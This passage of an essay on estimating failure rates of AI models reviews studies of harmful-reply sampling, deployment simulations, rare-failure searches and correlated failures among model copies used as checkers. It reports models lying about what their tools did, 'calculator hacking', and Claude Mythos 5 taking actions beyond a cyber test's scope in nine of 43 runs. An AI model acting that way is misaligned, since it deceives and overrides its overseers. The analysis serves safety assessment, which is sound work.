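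The difference is greatest for users who stay in one context. Suppose 1,000 customers each run the same job every day for a year, each from a different context, and one of these contexts is the patchy model's bad one. Both models will produce about 365 failures in total. With the even model, about 306 customers will see at least one failure, and most of them will see only one. With the patchy model, 999 customers will see none, and the other will see a failure every day, far more often than the published failure rate would suggest.

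If operating conditions change so that the bad context becomes ten times as common, the patchy model's failure rate rises to 1 in 100, while the even model's stays at 1 in 1,000. Anyone who finds the bad context can also reuse it to make the patchy model fail repeatedly.

### Repeated runs from one context

To find out whether real models are more like the first or the second, researchers have to measure p(x) in many separate contexts. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, did this for five small models with public weights, all trained by their developers to refuse harmful requests. They took 313 harmful requests from an existing benchmark, such as a request for help writing a deceptive email to obtain people's bank details, and ran each model 10,000 times on each request at temperature 1. A separate model trained as a judge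 decided which replies were harmful.

With one greedy reply per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 samples, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Repeated sampling could also show a difference between models that had looked equally safe. Qwen2.5-7B had the same greedy result as Llama-3.1-8B, but its share after 10,000 samples was 63.9%.

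The rise means that p(x) is often small but not zero, not that the models usually answer such requests. A p(x) that small is almost never detectable from a single reply. Even a request with no harmful replies in 10,000 runs could, by the standard's formula, have a p(x) of up to about 3 in 10,000 at 95% confidence.

To estimate lower values of p(x) with fewer runs, Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They altered each model's internal calculations so that harmful replies became common, and collected replies from the altered model. They then weighted each harmful reply by the original model's probability of writing it divided by the altered model's. If the altered model writes a reply once in 100 runs and the original would write it once in a million, that reply counts as 0.0001 of a harmful reply. The average of these weights over all runs estimates the original model's p(x). The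 estimates generally agreed with the direct counts but took 10 to 20 times fewer runs, and the method could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 runs.

Angell and colleagues then had another model rewrite 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, keeping the meaning. Small changes in wording often changed p(x) by several orders of magnitude. For the question "What is the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes?", the estimate for Phi-4 was about one in a million. For a rewrite that asked how xenophobic beliefs can be "most potently spread", it was 0.19. The lowest estimates, some far below one in a billion, are too small to confirm by direct counting. But when the researchers sampled from the original models, the rewrites with the highest estimates produced harmful replies sooner.

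These models therefore fall between the even and patchy extremes. Their per-context probabilities range from practically zero to almost one half and can differ widely between two contexts that a person would regard as the same request, so a single p(x) is a poor guide to r. The study does not give a value for r either, because ordinary users rarely send lists of harmful requests.

The chance that users will meet at least one very bad context, which r leaves out, can also be estimated. If a share q of contexts has a p(x) above some level, the chance of meeting at least one of them in n random contexts is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. With q at 1 in 1,000 and n at 1,000, that is 63%. Angell and colleagues estimated p(x) for 30% of their rewritten requests and used the results to predict how bad the worst of the other 70% would be. The predictions were close, though both groups were rewrites of the same requests.

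Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) made the largest direct count so far in *PosteriorBench*. They ran the model Qwen3.5-0.8B 50 million times on each of 20 prompts that people had sent to a chatbot, collecting a billion short replies, and used simple text searches to look for seven behaviours, such as swearing or switching to Chinese. For 108 of the 140 combinations of prompt and behaviour, they found at least 500 examples, enough to estimate p(x) with a standard error below 5% of its value. The 108 estimates ranged from about 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10.

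Xun and colleagues used this collection to test methods for producing rare replies with little compute, including the kind of alteration Angell and colleagues relied on. No method did this while staying faithful to the replies the original model would have given. This matters for importance sampling, because an altered model that seldom produces the original's usual kind of failure will give an unreliable estimate unless the researchers take a great many samples.

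### Contexts from real use

To estimate r, a developer needs contexts that occur as often in the test as they do in real use. OpenAI has a large supply of these in its users' past conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took conversations between ChatGPT users and an earlier model, removed identifying details and cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message. They had the new model write the next reply, and another model checked it for 20 categories of misbehaviour. Since the contexts are a random sample from D(x), the share of replies that show a given category of misbehaviour directly estimates r for that category.

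The researchers used conversations with GPT-5.2 to forecast how GPT-5.4 would behave. They fixed these forecasts after GPT-5.4's release but before looking at how it had behaved in use, then compared them with about 700,000 real conversations from March 2026. Over this and two earlier releases, the forecasts were generally within a factor of 2 to 5 of the real rates. For GPT-5.4 alone, 15 of the 20 forecasts were within a factor of 2.

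| Misbehaviour by GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.2's real rate | Forecast | GPT-5.4's real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about what its tools did | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Disallowed sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The rates are per 100,000 replies. The forecast for lying about tools was very good, correctly predicting a threefold increase. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, where the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched. The actual rate was 21 times the forecast.

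Williams and colleagues also compared their simulation's forecasts with the assumption that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2 had. The simulation was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories but not on average. It was more useful where behaviour had changed, and was more accurate in eight of the 11 categories in which the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5.

A forecast of r can be wrong because the test has the wrong D(x) or gives the wrong p(x). To separate the two, the researchers also ran GPT-5.4 on contexts from its own conversations. Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulation and the real service, which changed how the model behaved from the same context. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Replacing OpenAI's recent conversations with a public collection from 2023 and 2024 also increased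 the average error, from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44.

Failure rates also changed while a model was in use, even though its weights stayed the same. In the typical category, they varied more from week to week within one model's deployment than from one model to the next. OpenAI changed the standing instructions during these periods, so users were not the only cause, but those instructions are part of the context rather than the weights.

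The simulation can easily miss very rare failures. If a catastrophe happened once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million would have only about a 10% chance of containing at least one.

### Failures too rare to sample directly

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimated the probability of rare failures by searching through contexts rather than replies. They used greedy decoding for most of their models, so nearly all the randomness came from which prompt arrived, as in the urn model. Their main example of failure was a reply of 20,000 tokens or more, which wastes a lot of computing.

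They first defined an artificial D(x), a recipe that turns random numbers into prompts of 40 tokens. Their method then breaks one small probability into several larger ones. For a model called Nemotron-Nano-9B, it worked as follows:

1. They ran the model on 1,000 random prompts. The longest tenth of the replies had at least 637 tokens.
2. Starting from the prompts behind those replies, they made small random changes to find more prompts that passed 637 tokens. The longest tenth of the new set of replies had at least 1,267.
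3. They repeated the procedure from there, and 93% of the resulting set reached 20,000 tokens.

The estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.93 = 0.0093, from 2,800 runs in total. Eshra and colleagues compared the method with plain random sampling in four cases and the results agreed well, but they do not claim it is accurate for failures much rarer than those.

With the same recipe for prompts, the estimate was 0.0039 for Qwen3-14B, while Phi-4-reasoning ran past the limit on every prompt in the first sample. The researchers also tested two leading commercial models with their usual sampling on, and the estimate was about 0.013 for GPT-5.4 and 0.0003 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

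When Eshra and colleagues changed the recipe for building prompts, the estimates for the same model changed by up to two orders of magnitude. The estimate for Nemotron-Nano-9B was 0.0093 with prompts built from another model's vocabulary and 0.545 with prompts built from its own. The figures are useful for comparing models on the same prompts, but Eshra and colleagues conclude that they neither measure a failure rate intrinsic to the model nor predict how often it will fail in real use. Estimating r for real use would require both a realistic D(x) and a way of reaching rare failures.

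### Nine runs out of 43

Sometimes the only evidence for a failure rate is a few runs on one task. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how well several models could solve a cybersecurity challenge. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) states that in nine of 43 runs, its model Claude Mythos 5 took actions beyond the intended scope of the test. The model had internet access, and AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally block dangerous cyber activity.

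Nine out of 43 is about 21%. If the runs were independent and had the same probability of failure, a 95% interval for that probability would be roughly 11% to 35%. The true uncertainty is probably greater. AISI's *Incident Report* mentions that some agents found and used material that an earlier agent had left online, and that some runs had faulty instructions.

The 21% estimates p(x) for one task under one set-up, or an average over a few close variants, and not r. It is a rate per run, and each run has many steps, so it cannot be compared directly with OpenAI's rates per reply. It also does not carry over to other models on the same task, since AISI found unsanctioned actions in only one of 35 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

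An analyst would need to know two things to estimate a failure rate in ordinary use from the 21%: how often contexts like this one occur in ordinary use, and how the model behaves in all other contexts. If such contexts made up one in a million tasks, they would add about 0.2 failures per million tasks to r. If a company used the model only for security tests with the same set-up, the model's failure rate there could be close to 21%. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely the behaviour is in other contexts.

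## Uncertainty about which disposition the model has

AISI says it cannot tell how Claude Mythos 5 would behave in other contexts. The model already has a failure rate for any stated operating conditions, so AISI is uncertain about the value of that rate, not about a chance event. An assessor in this position has to work with two levels of probability: the model's failure rate r, and the assessor's credence in each value r might have.

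Take again the model that administers servers and might destroy the backups. Suppose an assessor has a credence of 0.7 that it never would, 0.2 that it does so on 1 demand in 10,000, and 0.1 that it does so on 1 in 100. The probability of a failure on the next demand is the average of these rates, weighted by the credences:

0.7 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00102.

That is about 1 in 1,000, although the assessor does not think the model could have that rate. About 98% of the figure comes from the possibility the assessor considers least likely.

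Structural engineers use the same two-layer model. In *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026) describe an inner layer for chance variation, such as the wind load on a building, and an outer layer for the engineer's beliefs about the size and spread of that variation. In their example, a structure fails when the load exceeds its strength. With an average strength of 50 (standard deviation 10) and an average load of 20 (standard deviation 4), the failure probability is 0.0027. If the engineer knows both averages and the strength's standard deviation only to within 10%, and the load's standard deviation only to within 25%, the failure probability could be anywhere from about 0.00005 to 0.028. Li and colleagues warn that blending the two layers can bias an analysis, though they accept a single average once enough data have narrowed the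 outer layer.

### Lewis's principle

The averaging step assumes that someone who knew r would adopt it as their credence in a failure. The philosopher David Lewis (1980), in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance*, turned this assumption into a rule. Let C be a reasonable person's initial credences, A an outcome such as heads, X the proposition that the chance of A is x, and E any admissible evidence. Then

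C(A, given X and E) = x.

Lewis named the rule the Principal Principle because he thought it captured everything we know about chance. In his example, someone is certain that a coin is fair. Even if they learn that it landed heads in 86 of its last 100 tosses, their credence in heads on the next toss should still be 50%, as long as they remain certain that the coin is fair. The past tosses are admissible evidence because they are relevant to the next toss only as evidence about its chance of landing heads. A report from a reliable witness who has already seen the coin land is inadmissible because it is direct evidence of the outcome.

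An engineer who was certain of a model's failure rate r should therefore ignore the developer's reputation and the model's clean record when predicting the next demand. In practice, no one is certain of r, so this evidence matters, and the principle leads to the weighted average used for the server model.

Chances also change with time. Lewis described someone who enters a labyrinth at 11:00 with a 42% chance of reaching the centre by noon. Wrong turns lower the chance to 26% by 11:30, and lucky ones raise it to 78% by 11:45. A model's chance of failure also changes during a demand. In the earlier server example, it is 0.00059 before anyone knows which task will arrive. If the task is one where only deleting the backups will save enough time, the chance rises to 0.05, and it changes again with every token the model writes. An assessor who knows the context should use p(x), not r.

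Lewis meant chance as a feature of the physical world, and it is debatable whether a language model's outputs involve chance in this sense, since its sampling is not strictly random. But the two-level picture can also be justified without assuming that chance exists.

### De Finetti's theorem

The mathematician Bruno de Finetti held that probabilities describe a person's beliefs, not the world. In a 1974 preface, which Bayesian Spectacles' *PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST (Part III)* reproduces, he applied this even to facts that a person could compute but is unwilling to make the effort to. A language model's reply under an unknown seed is a fact of this kind.

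His theorem, which Poirier (2010), in *Exchangeability, Representation Theorems, and Subjectivity*, sets out for economists, starts from a judgement about order. Write 1 for a demand on which the model fails and 0 for one on which it doesn't. An assessor's beliefs are exchangeable if the probability of a record depends only on how many failures it contains and not on when they occur, so that 011, 101 and 110 are equally probable. If this holds for records of any length, there must be a distribution F such that the probability of any particular record with s failures in n demands is

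∫ rˢ(1 − r)ⁿ⁻ˢ dF(r).

In this two-level picture, the assessor reasons exactly as if the model had an unknown failure rate r and the demands were independent once r was known. F represents the assessor's beliefs about the share of demands that would fail in the long run. The assessor doesn't have to assume that such a rate exists, because its existence follows from the judgement that order doesn't matter. Exchangeability also reduces the numbers needed to fully specify beliefs about ten demands from 1,023 to ten.

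Exchangeable demands are usually dependent from the assessor's point of view, because each result gives information about r and therefore about the next result. Poirier points out that this dependence makes learning possible. An assessor who insisted that demands were independent, each with a failure probability of 0.01, would still have to give 0.01 as the probability of failure on the next demand after watching the model fail a thousand times in a row.

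Whether an assessor's beliefs are exchangeable depends on what the assessor can tell apart. It is reasonable to treat a series of contexts as exchangeable if they are drawn at random from the same use and given to the same version of a model. It is unreasonable if the series mixes tests with real use and the assessor suspects that the model behaves differently in the two. The assessor then needs separate failure rates for tests and use, and a belief about how they are related, because test results give no information about failures in use if the two rates are unrelated.

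### What clean tests can rule out

Suppose an assessor has a credence of 0.05 that a model has a harmful disposition, and that a model with this disposition fails on 1% of demands like those in the test. Choosing the 0.05 is a separate problem, but once the assessor has chosen it, they can calculate how test results should change it.

The tester runs 300 demands and sees no failure. A model without the disposition was certain to produce this result, while a model with it had a probability of 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.049. By Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising credences in the light of evidence, the credence that the disposition is present becomes

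(0.05 × 0.049) / (0.05 × 0.049 + 0.95 × 1) ≈ 0.0026.

The probability of a failure on the next such demand falls from 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005 to about 0.000026.

Suppose the disposition appears only in contexts the test does not include. The model is then certain to pass whether or not it has the disposition, so both probabilities in the formula are 1 and the credence stays at 0.05. The table gives the credence that the disposition is present after different numbers of clean tests.

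| Clean tests | If it would appear in 1% of tests | If it would appear in 0.1% of tests | If it would never appear in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 100 | 1.9% | 4.5% | 5% |
| 300 | 0.26% | 3.8% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 0.0002% | 1.9% | 5% |

A real assessor will not know which column applies. If they divide the 5% equally between a disposition that appears in 1% of tests and one that never does, 300 clean tests reduce the total to about 2.7%. Nearly all of that is the probability of the disposition that never appears in tests, which has risen slightly, from 2.5% to 2.6%. A million more clean tests would not bring the total below 2.5%.

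One failure changes the credence much more than one clean test does. If "absent" means that the model never fails, one genuine failure raises the credence in the disposition to 1, however many clean tests came before. "Never" is probably too strong for a language model, since Angell and colleagues found that harmful replies often have a small probability even in models trained to refuse. But even if a model without the disposition fails once in a million demands, one failure after 300 clean tests would raise the credence from 0.0026 to 0.96.

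Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2015) study a similar question about software in *Conservative claims about the probability of perfection of software-based systems*. They call a program perfect if it will never fail in a specific operating environment, and they ask how an assessor's credence in perfection should grow as the program runs without failing. They limit the idea to programs simple enough that perfection is a realistic possibility, and a language model is not that simple. Their definition is still a useful precedent because it ties the claim to an environment. A program could be perfect in one industrial plant but not in another, and a model could likewise lack a harmful disposition in one environment but not in another.

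### A hundred demands with the same average

An assessor needs only the average of r to predict the outcome of one demand. For several demands, the assessor also needs to know how much of the uncertainty is shared between them. Suppose two models will each face 100 demands. The assessor is sure that the "known-rate" model has a 1% chance of failing on each demand, independently of the others. The "all-or-nothing" model either fails on every demand or never fails, and the assessor has 1% credence that it fails on every demand.

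| Over 100 demands | Known-rate model | All-or-nothing model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of failure on any one demand | 1% | 1% |
| Expected number of failures | 1 | 1 |
| Variance of the number of failures | 0.99 | 99 |
| Chance of at least one failure | 63% | 1% |
| Chance of ten or more failures | about 1 in 13 million | 1% |
| Chance that two chosen demands both fail | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |

The variances come from one formula. If m is the average of r and V is the variance of the assessor's credence distribution over r, the number of failures in n demands has the variance

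n·m(1 − m) + n(n − 1)·V.

The first part is 0.99 for both models. The second part is zero for the known-rate model, because V is zero, and 98.01 for the all-or-nothing model, whose V is 0.0099. With a single demand, n − 1 is zero, so the two models are indistinguishable. As n grows, the all-or-nothing model's second part increases roughly with the square of n and soon becomes much larger than the first.

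The same arithmetic shows how a population of human operators differs from a single AI model. Suppose 100 plants each face one demand. If each plant has its own crew, drawn at random from a population in which one crew in a hundred always fails, the known-rate column applies. The assessor knows nothing about any particular crew, but that uncertainty largely averages out across the plants. If all 100 plants run copies of one model, and the assessor has a 1% credence that this model always fails, the all-or-nothing column applies and the uncertainty doesn't average out. Real crews may share training and procedures, so they would fall somewhere in between.

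Copies also make poor safeguards for each other. If a company uses a second copy of the all-or-nothing model to check the first, the probability that both fail is 1 in 100, because whenever the first copy fails the checker fails too. Multiplying the two failure probabilities (0.01 × 0.01) would wrongly give 1 in 10,000. Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013), in *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand*, note that even when separate teams write two programs, the programs' failures usually tend to coincide, so multiplying their failure probabilities gives too low a figure for the pair.

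### Whether the distinction matters

A sceptic could reply that the expected number of failures is 1 in both columns, and that a decision-maker who wants to minimise expected loss needs only that number. National Academies Press' *Treatment of Uncertainty* makes this argument with a coin toss. The uncertainty is all aleatory before the toss and all epistemic afterwards, while the coin is still covered, but no sensible person would change their bet because of that difference.

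The panel that wrote this was reviewing a method for estimating earthquake hazards, which required analysts to keep the two kinds of uncertainty apart throughout. It objected that the division depends on an arbitrary choice of model. An analyst can treat earthquakes as random events spread over a region, or as the product of particular faults in unknown positions. The average hazard is about the same either way, but the analyst who models the faults reports far more epistemic uncertainty. Similarly, an analyst can treat a language model's seed as random or as a fixed but unknown value. PNNL, an American national laboratory, reports a milder version of this view among nuclear risk analysts, some of whom think the ambiguity is unimportant if it does not affect the insights that decisions are based on.

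The sceptic is right about a single demand, and also about many demands if the total loss is the sum of the individual losses and the decision is final. Suppose each destroyed backup costs a company $1,000. The expected loss over 100 demands is $1,000 with either model, so a safeguard that prevented every failure would be worth the same in both cases.

The sceptic is also right that calling uncertainty epistemic doesn't by itself change the distribution of failures. If 100 coins have already been tossed and covered, and each has an independent 1% chance of being a failure, the uncertainty is entirely epistemic, yet the number of failures has the same distribution as in the known-rate model. The all-or-nothing model differs because one unknown fact, the model's disposition, determines the outcome of all 100 demands. Sampling randomness can also be described as ignorance of the seeds, but this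 doesn't change the distribution, because each demand has its own seed.

Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) reach a similar conclusion in *Aleatory or epistemic? Does it matter?* They think classifying uncertainties as aleatory or epistemic is useful because it identifies which ones more data or better models could reduce. They consider it more important that epistemic uncertainty can make events depend on each other, which an analyst who misclassifies it may overlook.

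The dependence matters when the total loss isn't proportional to the number of failures. A company might be able to rebuild a few lost backups but go bankrupt if it lost ten at once. The chance of losing ten is negligible with the known-rate model and 1% with the all-or-nothing model. But if the first leak of a secret does all the damage, the known-rate model is much worse, because its chance of at least one failure is 63%, compared with 1% for the all-or-nothing model.

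The distinction also affects what a test is worth. Suppose the company would gain $800 from having the model do all 100 tasks, and still loses $1,000 per failure. The expected loss is $1,000 with either model, so without a test it should turn down both. A harmless test on one task would be worthless for the known-rate model, because the company already knows the failure rate and a pass would not change it. For the all-or-nothing model, the same test would show whether the model always fails or never does. There is a 0.99 probability that it passes and the company can safely use it, so the test is worth 0.99 × $800 = $792. Following the sceptic's advice would therefore cost the company money, even though the losses add up and it cares only about expected values.

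If the company can stop using the model after a failure, it may not need the test. With the all-or-nothing model, it has a 1% chance of losing $1,000 and otherwise gains $800, for an expected profit of about $782. Stopping early does not make the known-rate model profitable, because every task brings in $8 and has an expected loss of $10. Learning from the first failure only works if someone notices it and the company can survive it, so a developer cannot plan to learn from a catastrophe this way.

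The sceptics' own sources take learning into account. The earthquake panel held that decisions should rest on the average hazard alone only if that average will stay constant over the life of the project. If new knowledge could change the average, the decision should account for the possible changes. If a new estimate puts a building above the legal hazard limit, the owner faces a large bill for strengthening it, but the owner gains little if the estimate falls. *Decision making with epistemic uncertainty under safety constraints* (2009) reaches a similar result for the design of buildings in earthquake zones. The best decision depends on the total uncertainty and how it may vary during the building's life, not on which part of it is aleatory. When the calculation includes this variation and the safety rules, it pays to build stronger than the rules require at the time of construction.

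The same reasoning applies to a rule for AI models. Suppose a regulator allowed a failure probability of at most 0.001 per demand. The model with a 5% chance of a disposition that causes failures on 1% of demands would comply, because its failure probability is 0.0005. But after a single failure that probability would rise to about 0.01, ten times the limit, and everyone who relied on the model would have to stop using it. If the model's failure rate were known to be 0.0005, a single failure would not change the figure, and they could keep using it.

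### Reasoning from part of a prior

The calculations so far needed a complete prior, meaning a credence for every possible value of r before testing. Few assessors can honestly supply one. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, point out that people often use a mathematically convenient curve instead, which adds assumptions nobody has justified. This may do no harm when the data contain plenty of failures, but when there are few or none, the conclusion depends heavily on the curve.

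In their alternative, conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only beliefs they can defend, such as a credence θ that the failure rate is no higher than some demanding engineering goal ε. Many complete priors are consistent with that one statement. The method uses the one that gives the least favourable answer given the test results, so any other prior consistent with the assessor's beliefs would support at least as much confidence.

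Suppose the assessor wants to claim that r is at most p, a less demanding figure than ε, after n demands without failure. In the least favourable prior, a system that meets the goal only just meets it, and all the remaining credence lies just above p. A system slightly worse than the claim is the hardest kind of bad system for clean tests to rule out. The assessor's confidence in the claim is then at least

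θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

Zhao and colleagues applied this to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the US had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. The classical calculation requires 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that a car is at least as safe. An assessor who was already 90% confident that the car was a hundred times safer than human drivers would need only 69 million, while one who was 10% confident would need 476 million.

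An AI developer could use the formula for more modest claims. According to the table in IEC 61508, 99% confidence that a model fails on at most 1 demand in 1,000 requires about 4,600 demands without failure. An assessor with a prior credence of 0.95 that the model fails on at most 1 demand in 100,000 needs about 1,670 to reach the same confidence in the 1-in-1,000 bound. With a prior credence of 0.5 the number is about 4,640, and with 0.1 it is about 6,860. The formula also covers the 300-test example if the 0.95 is a credence that the model never fails. The least favourable prior for the claim "r is at most 1%" puts the other 0.05 just above 1%, so 300 tests without failure support at least 99.7% confidence. For "r is at most 0.1%", the same tests support only about 96%.

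No amount of failure-free testing can support a claim that r is below the goal, ε. The assessor said only that r is probably no higher than ε, so a method that assumes the worst has to allow for r being exactly ε. An assessor who wants to claim a rate of 1 in a million must have some justified belief about rates that low before testing begins.

A failure adds many miles to the testing this method requires. After one fatality, an assessor who started with a uniform prior, which treats all failure rates as equally likely, would need about 1.15 billion miles in total to support a bound of roughly 4 fatalities per billion miles with 95% confidence. The conservative method requires 3.9 billion, even if the assessor starts out 90% confident that the car meets the goal. A car that met such a strict goal would hardly ever have a fatal accident, so one fatality casts serious doubt on the belief that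 the car meets it.

Zhao and colleagues warn that an assumption can be conservative for one purpose and optimistic for another. After the 300 clean tests, the prior that is least favourable to the claim "r is at most 1%" gives a failure probability of about 0.000026 on the next demand. But if the assessor specified only a 0.05 credence, before the tests, that the failure rate was above zero, the least favourable rate for predicting the next demand is about 0.34%. A much higher rate would probably have caused a failure during the tests, and a much lower one would make failure on the next demand less likely. The failure probability on the next demand could then be as high as 0.000063, more than twice the figure from the first prior.

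High confidence in a low failure rate can still leave a probability of failure far above that rate. Suppose that, after seeing all the evidence, an assessor is 99% confident that the model's failure rate r is below one in a million, but can say nothing about how high r might be otherwise. In the worst case, the model always fails if the claim is wrong, so the probability of failure on the next demand is just over 0.01. Littlewood and Povyakalo found the same effect for a system with two programs that fails only when both do. Their assessor was 95% confident that the first program's failure rate was below 1 in 100,000, and 95% confident that the chance of the second being imperfect was below 1 in 100. The bound on the system's failure probability was still about 0.05, almost the same as the assessor's doubt. When the assessor could also rule out very high values with certainty, the bound fell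 to 1 in 100,000 or less. Ruling out very high failure rates may therefore reduce the average failure probability more than tightening an already strict bound.

All these results assume that the system stays the same, which AI models rarely do for long. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Chambers (2025) argued that changing a single parameter in a neural network invalidates any claim based on its safe operating hours. Chambers was answering a message from Lorenzo Strigini, a co-author of the self-driving study. Strigini agreed that the assumption is normally wrong but still found the calculation useful, because a claim that fails even under ideal conditions is clearly overoptimistic.

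Zhao and colleagues also calculated how much evidence carries over to a new version. Suppose an assessor was 90% confident beforehand that a car met a strict safety goal. After the car has driven 69 million miles without a fatality, the assessor can claim that it is as safe as human drivers. If the assessor is certain that a new version is no worse, the new version needs no further testing. At 99% confidence, it has to drive about 19 million miles of its own. At 80%, it needs about 170 million, far more than the old version did. This is because the assessor's belief that the new version is no worse is weaker than the initial belief that the old version met the strict goal.

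Beyond a certain point, more failure-free miles by the old version even increase the number of miles the new one has to drive. In the least favourable prior, the assessor's doubt about the update is that the old version is nearly perfect and the new one just misses the required bound. Each failure-free mile by the old version makes it more believable that the old version is nearly perfect, and only tests of the new version can refute the assumption that it misses the bound.

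## Which population a single model could belong to

The calculations in the last section all started from a credence somebody had to choose, such as the 5% credence that a model has a harmful disposition. An engineer who gives a plant's permanent crew a 10% chance of being weak can point to a population in which one crew in ten is weak. If an assessor could name a similar population for an AI model, the 5% would also be a frequency, and other people could check it by counting.

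### The reference class problem

A reference class is a group in which an analyst measures how often something happens in order to give one member a probability. Every case belongs to many such groups. Suppose researchers have found a harmful disposition in 4 of 40 language models of similar ability, in 3 of the 12 that had similar training, and in none of the 8 from one developer. A new model that fits all three descriptions could have a probability of 10%, 25% or 0%, and the counts don't show which is right. The analyst could look only at models that fit all three descriptions, but there may be just two or three of them, and adding enough further detail would leave only the new model in the group.

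Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that versions of the problem also arise for theories that treat probability as a physical tendency or a degree of belief, unless those theories say too little to guide decisions. Part of his answer is to treat every probability as conditional. The probability of the disposition given the developer and its probability given the training method are then different quantities that do not contradict each other. But someone deciding whether to use the model still needs to know which one to act on.

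*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical tools can greatly reduce the reference class problem for someone who predicts many individual cases at once, though they cannot settle it for any one individual. A health insurer predicts many cases, but the assessor of a new AI model has only one.

An assessor might plausibly use any of four populations: the running copies of the model, the other models that the same training could have produced, the developer's earlier models, or all comparable models.

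### Copies of the model

A company may run 10,000 copies of a model at once. If 100 of them destroy a backup today, 1% of the copies failed. But the copies share one disposition and differ only in their contexts and sampling. The 1% therefore estimates the failure rate r, not the share of copies with a harmful disposition, which is either 0 or 100%.

This is also why a second copy of a model is a poor checker, as we saw with the all-or-nothing model. Unlike a second human checker, who is a new draw from the population of workers, a second copy is the same draw again.

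Even two people's errors are rarely independent. Suppose a worker makes an error with probability 0.01 and a colleague who checks the work would miss it with probability 0.01. Multiplying gives 0.0001 for an error that gets past both, but this assumes independence, which Swain and Guttmann regard as most unusual. Both people may be under the same stress or expect to see the same thing. Their handbook advises analysts to assume more dependence the more alike two people are in status, training and responsibility. Complete dependence, where the checker misses every error the worker makes, is also unusual.

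The handbook defines five levels of dependence. In the table, k is the probability that the second person would fail if nothing connected the two. The last column assumes that the first person also fails with probability 0.01.

| Dependence | Chance the second fails if the first did | With k = 0.01 | Chance that both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | k | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Low | (1 + 19k)/20 | 0.06 | 0.0006 |
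| Moderate | (1 + 6k)/7 | 0.15 | 0.0015 |
| High | (1 + k)/2 | 0.51 | 0.005 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |

Even low dependence makes a double failure six times as likely as it would be under independence. For small k, the second column is close to 0.05, 0.15 or 0.5 however reliable the checker is, so a more careful checker hardly helps beyond a certain point.

Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, show that all five rows follow from one formula, a + (1 − a)k, where the degree of dependence a is 0, 1/20, 1/7, 1/2 or 1. They point out that the values of a never had a documented technical basis, although analysts have used them unchanged for more than forty years. Swain and Guttmann chose them because the results looked believable, after rejecting a version in which even low dependence gave about 0.25.

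Yang and Park have begun to estimate the degree of dependence, *a*, from data on students who operated a simplified reactor simulator. For one pair of actions, 5 of 15 students failed the first action and one of those five also failed the second, which gives an *a* of about 20%. Their estimates for eight pairs of actions ranged from 20% to 100%. Each estimate is based on only one or two cases in which a student failed both actions. The same student also performed both actions, so the estimates provide little evidence about two people checking each other.

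There is much more data on copies of an AI model. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) reports 6,000 missions in which one copy of mistral-small-24b handed its output to a second copy. The study used fixed rules, not another model, to judge whether each copy had failed. The first copy failed on 39.4% of the missions and the second on 37.2%. If the failures had been independent, both copies would have failed on 14.6% of missions, but both failed on 36.3%. Both failed on 2,177 (90%) of the 2,418 missions on which at least one did.

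The second copy failed 92% of the time when the first failed, but only 1.4% of the time when the first succeeded. With 37.2% as k, the handbook's formula gives a degree of dependence of about 0.87, far above the 0.5 the handbook uses for high dependence between people.

The handoff could explain some of this, because a bad output from the first copy makes the second one's job harder. But when Bhardwaj and colleagues gave two copies the same mission separately, so that neither saw the other's output, both failed in about 83% of the missions where either did. When one of the pair was another company's model, this overlap was still about 79% in the handoff and about 64% when the two worked separately. Some missions are probably hard for many models.

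The "even" model described earlier fails in 1 run in 1,000 whatever the context, so two copies given the same task would fail independently, while two copies of the "patchy" model would always fail together. The copies in this experiment behaved much more like the patchy model. But their failures were frequent and the model was fairly small, so rare sabotage might not overlap in the same way. A company that relies on a second copy would need to measure the overlap for the failure it is worried about, which is difficult if that failure hardly ever happens in tests.

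### A program as a random draw

The weights of a finished model are fixed, but training could have produced different ones because it involves random choices, such as the starting values of the weights and the order of the data. A seed determines these choices, just as a seed determines the sampling of tokens. An assessor could therefore treat the model as one draw from all the models that the same training could have produced.

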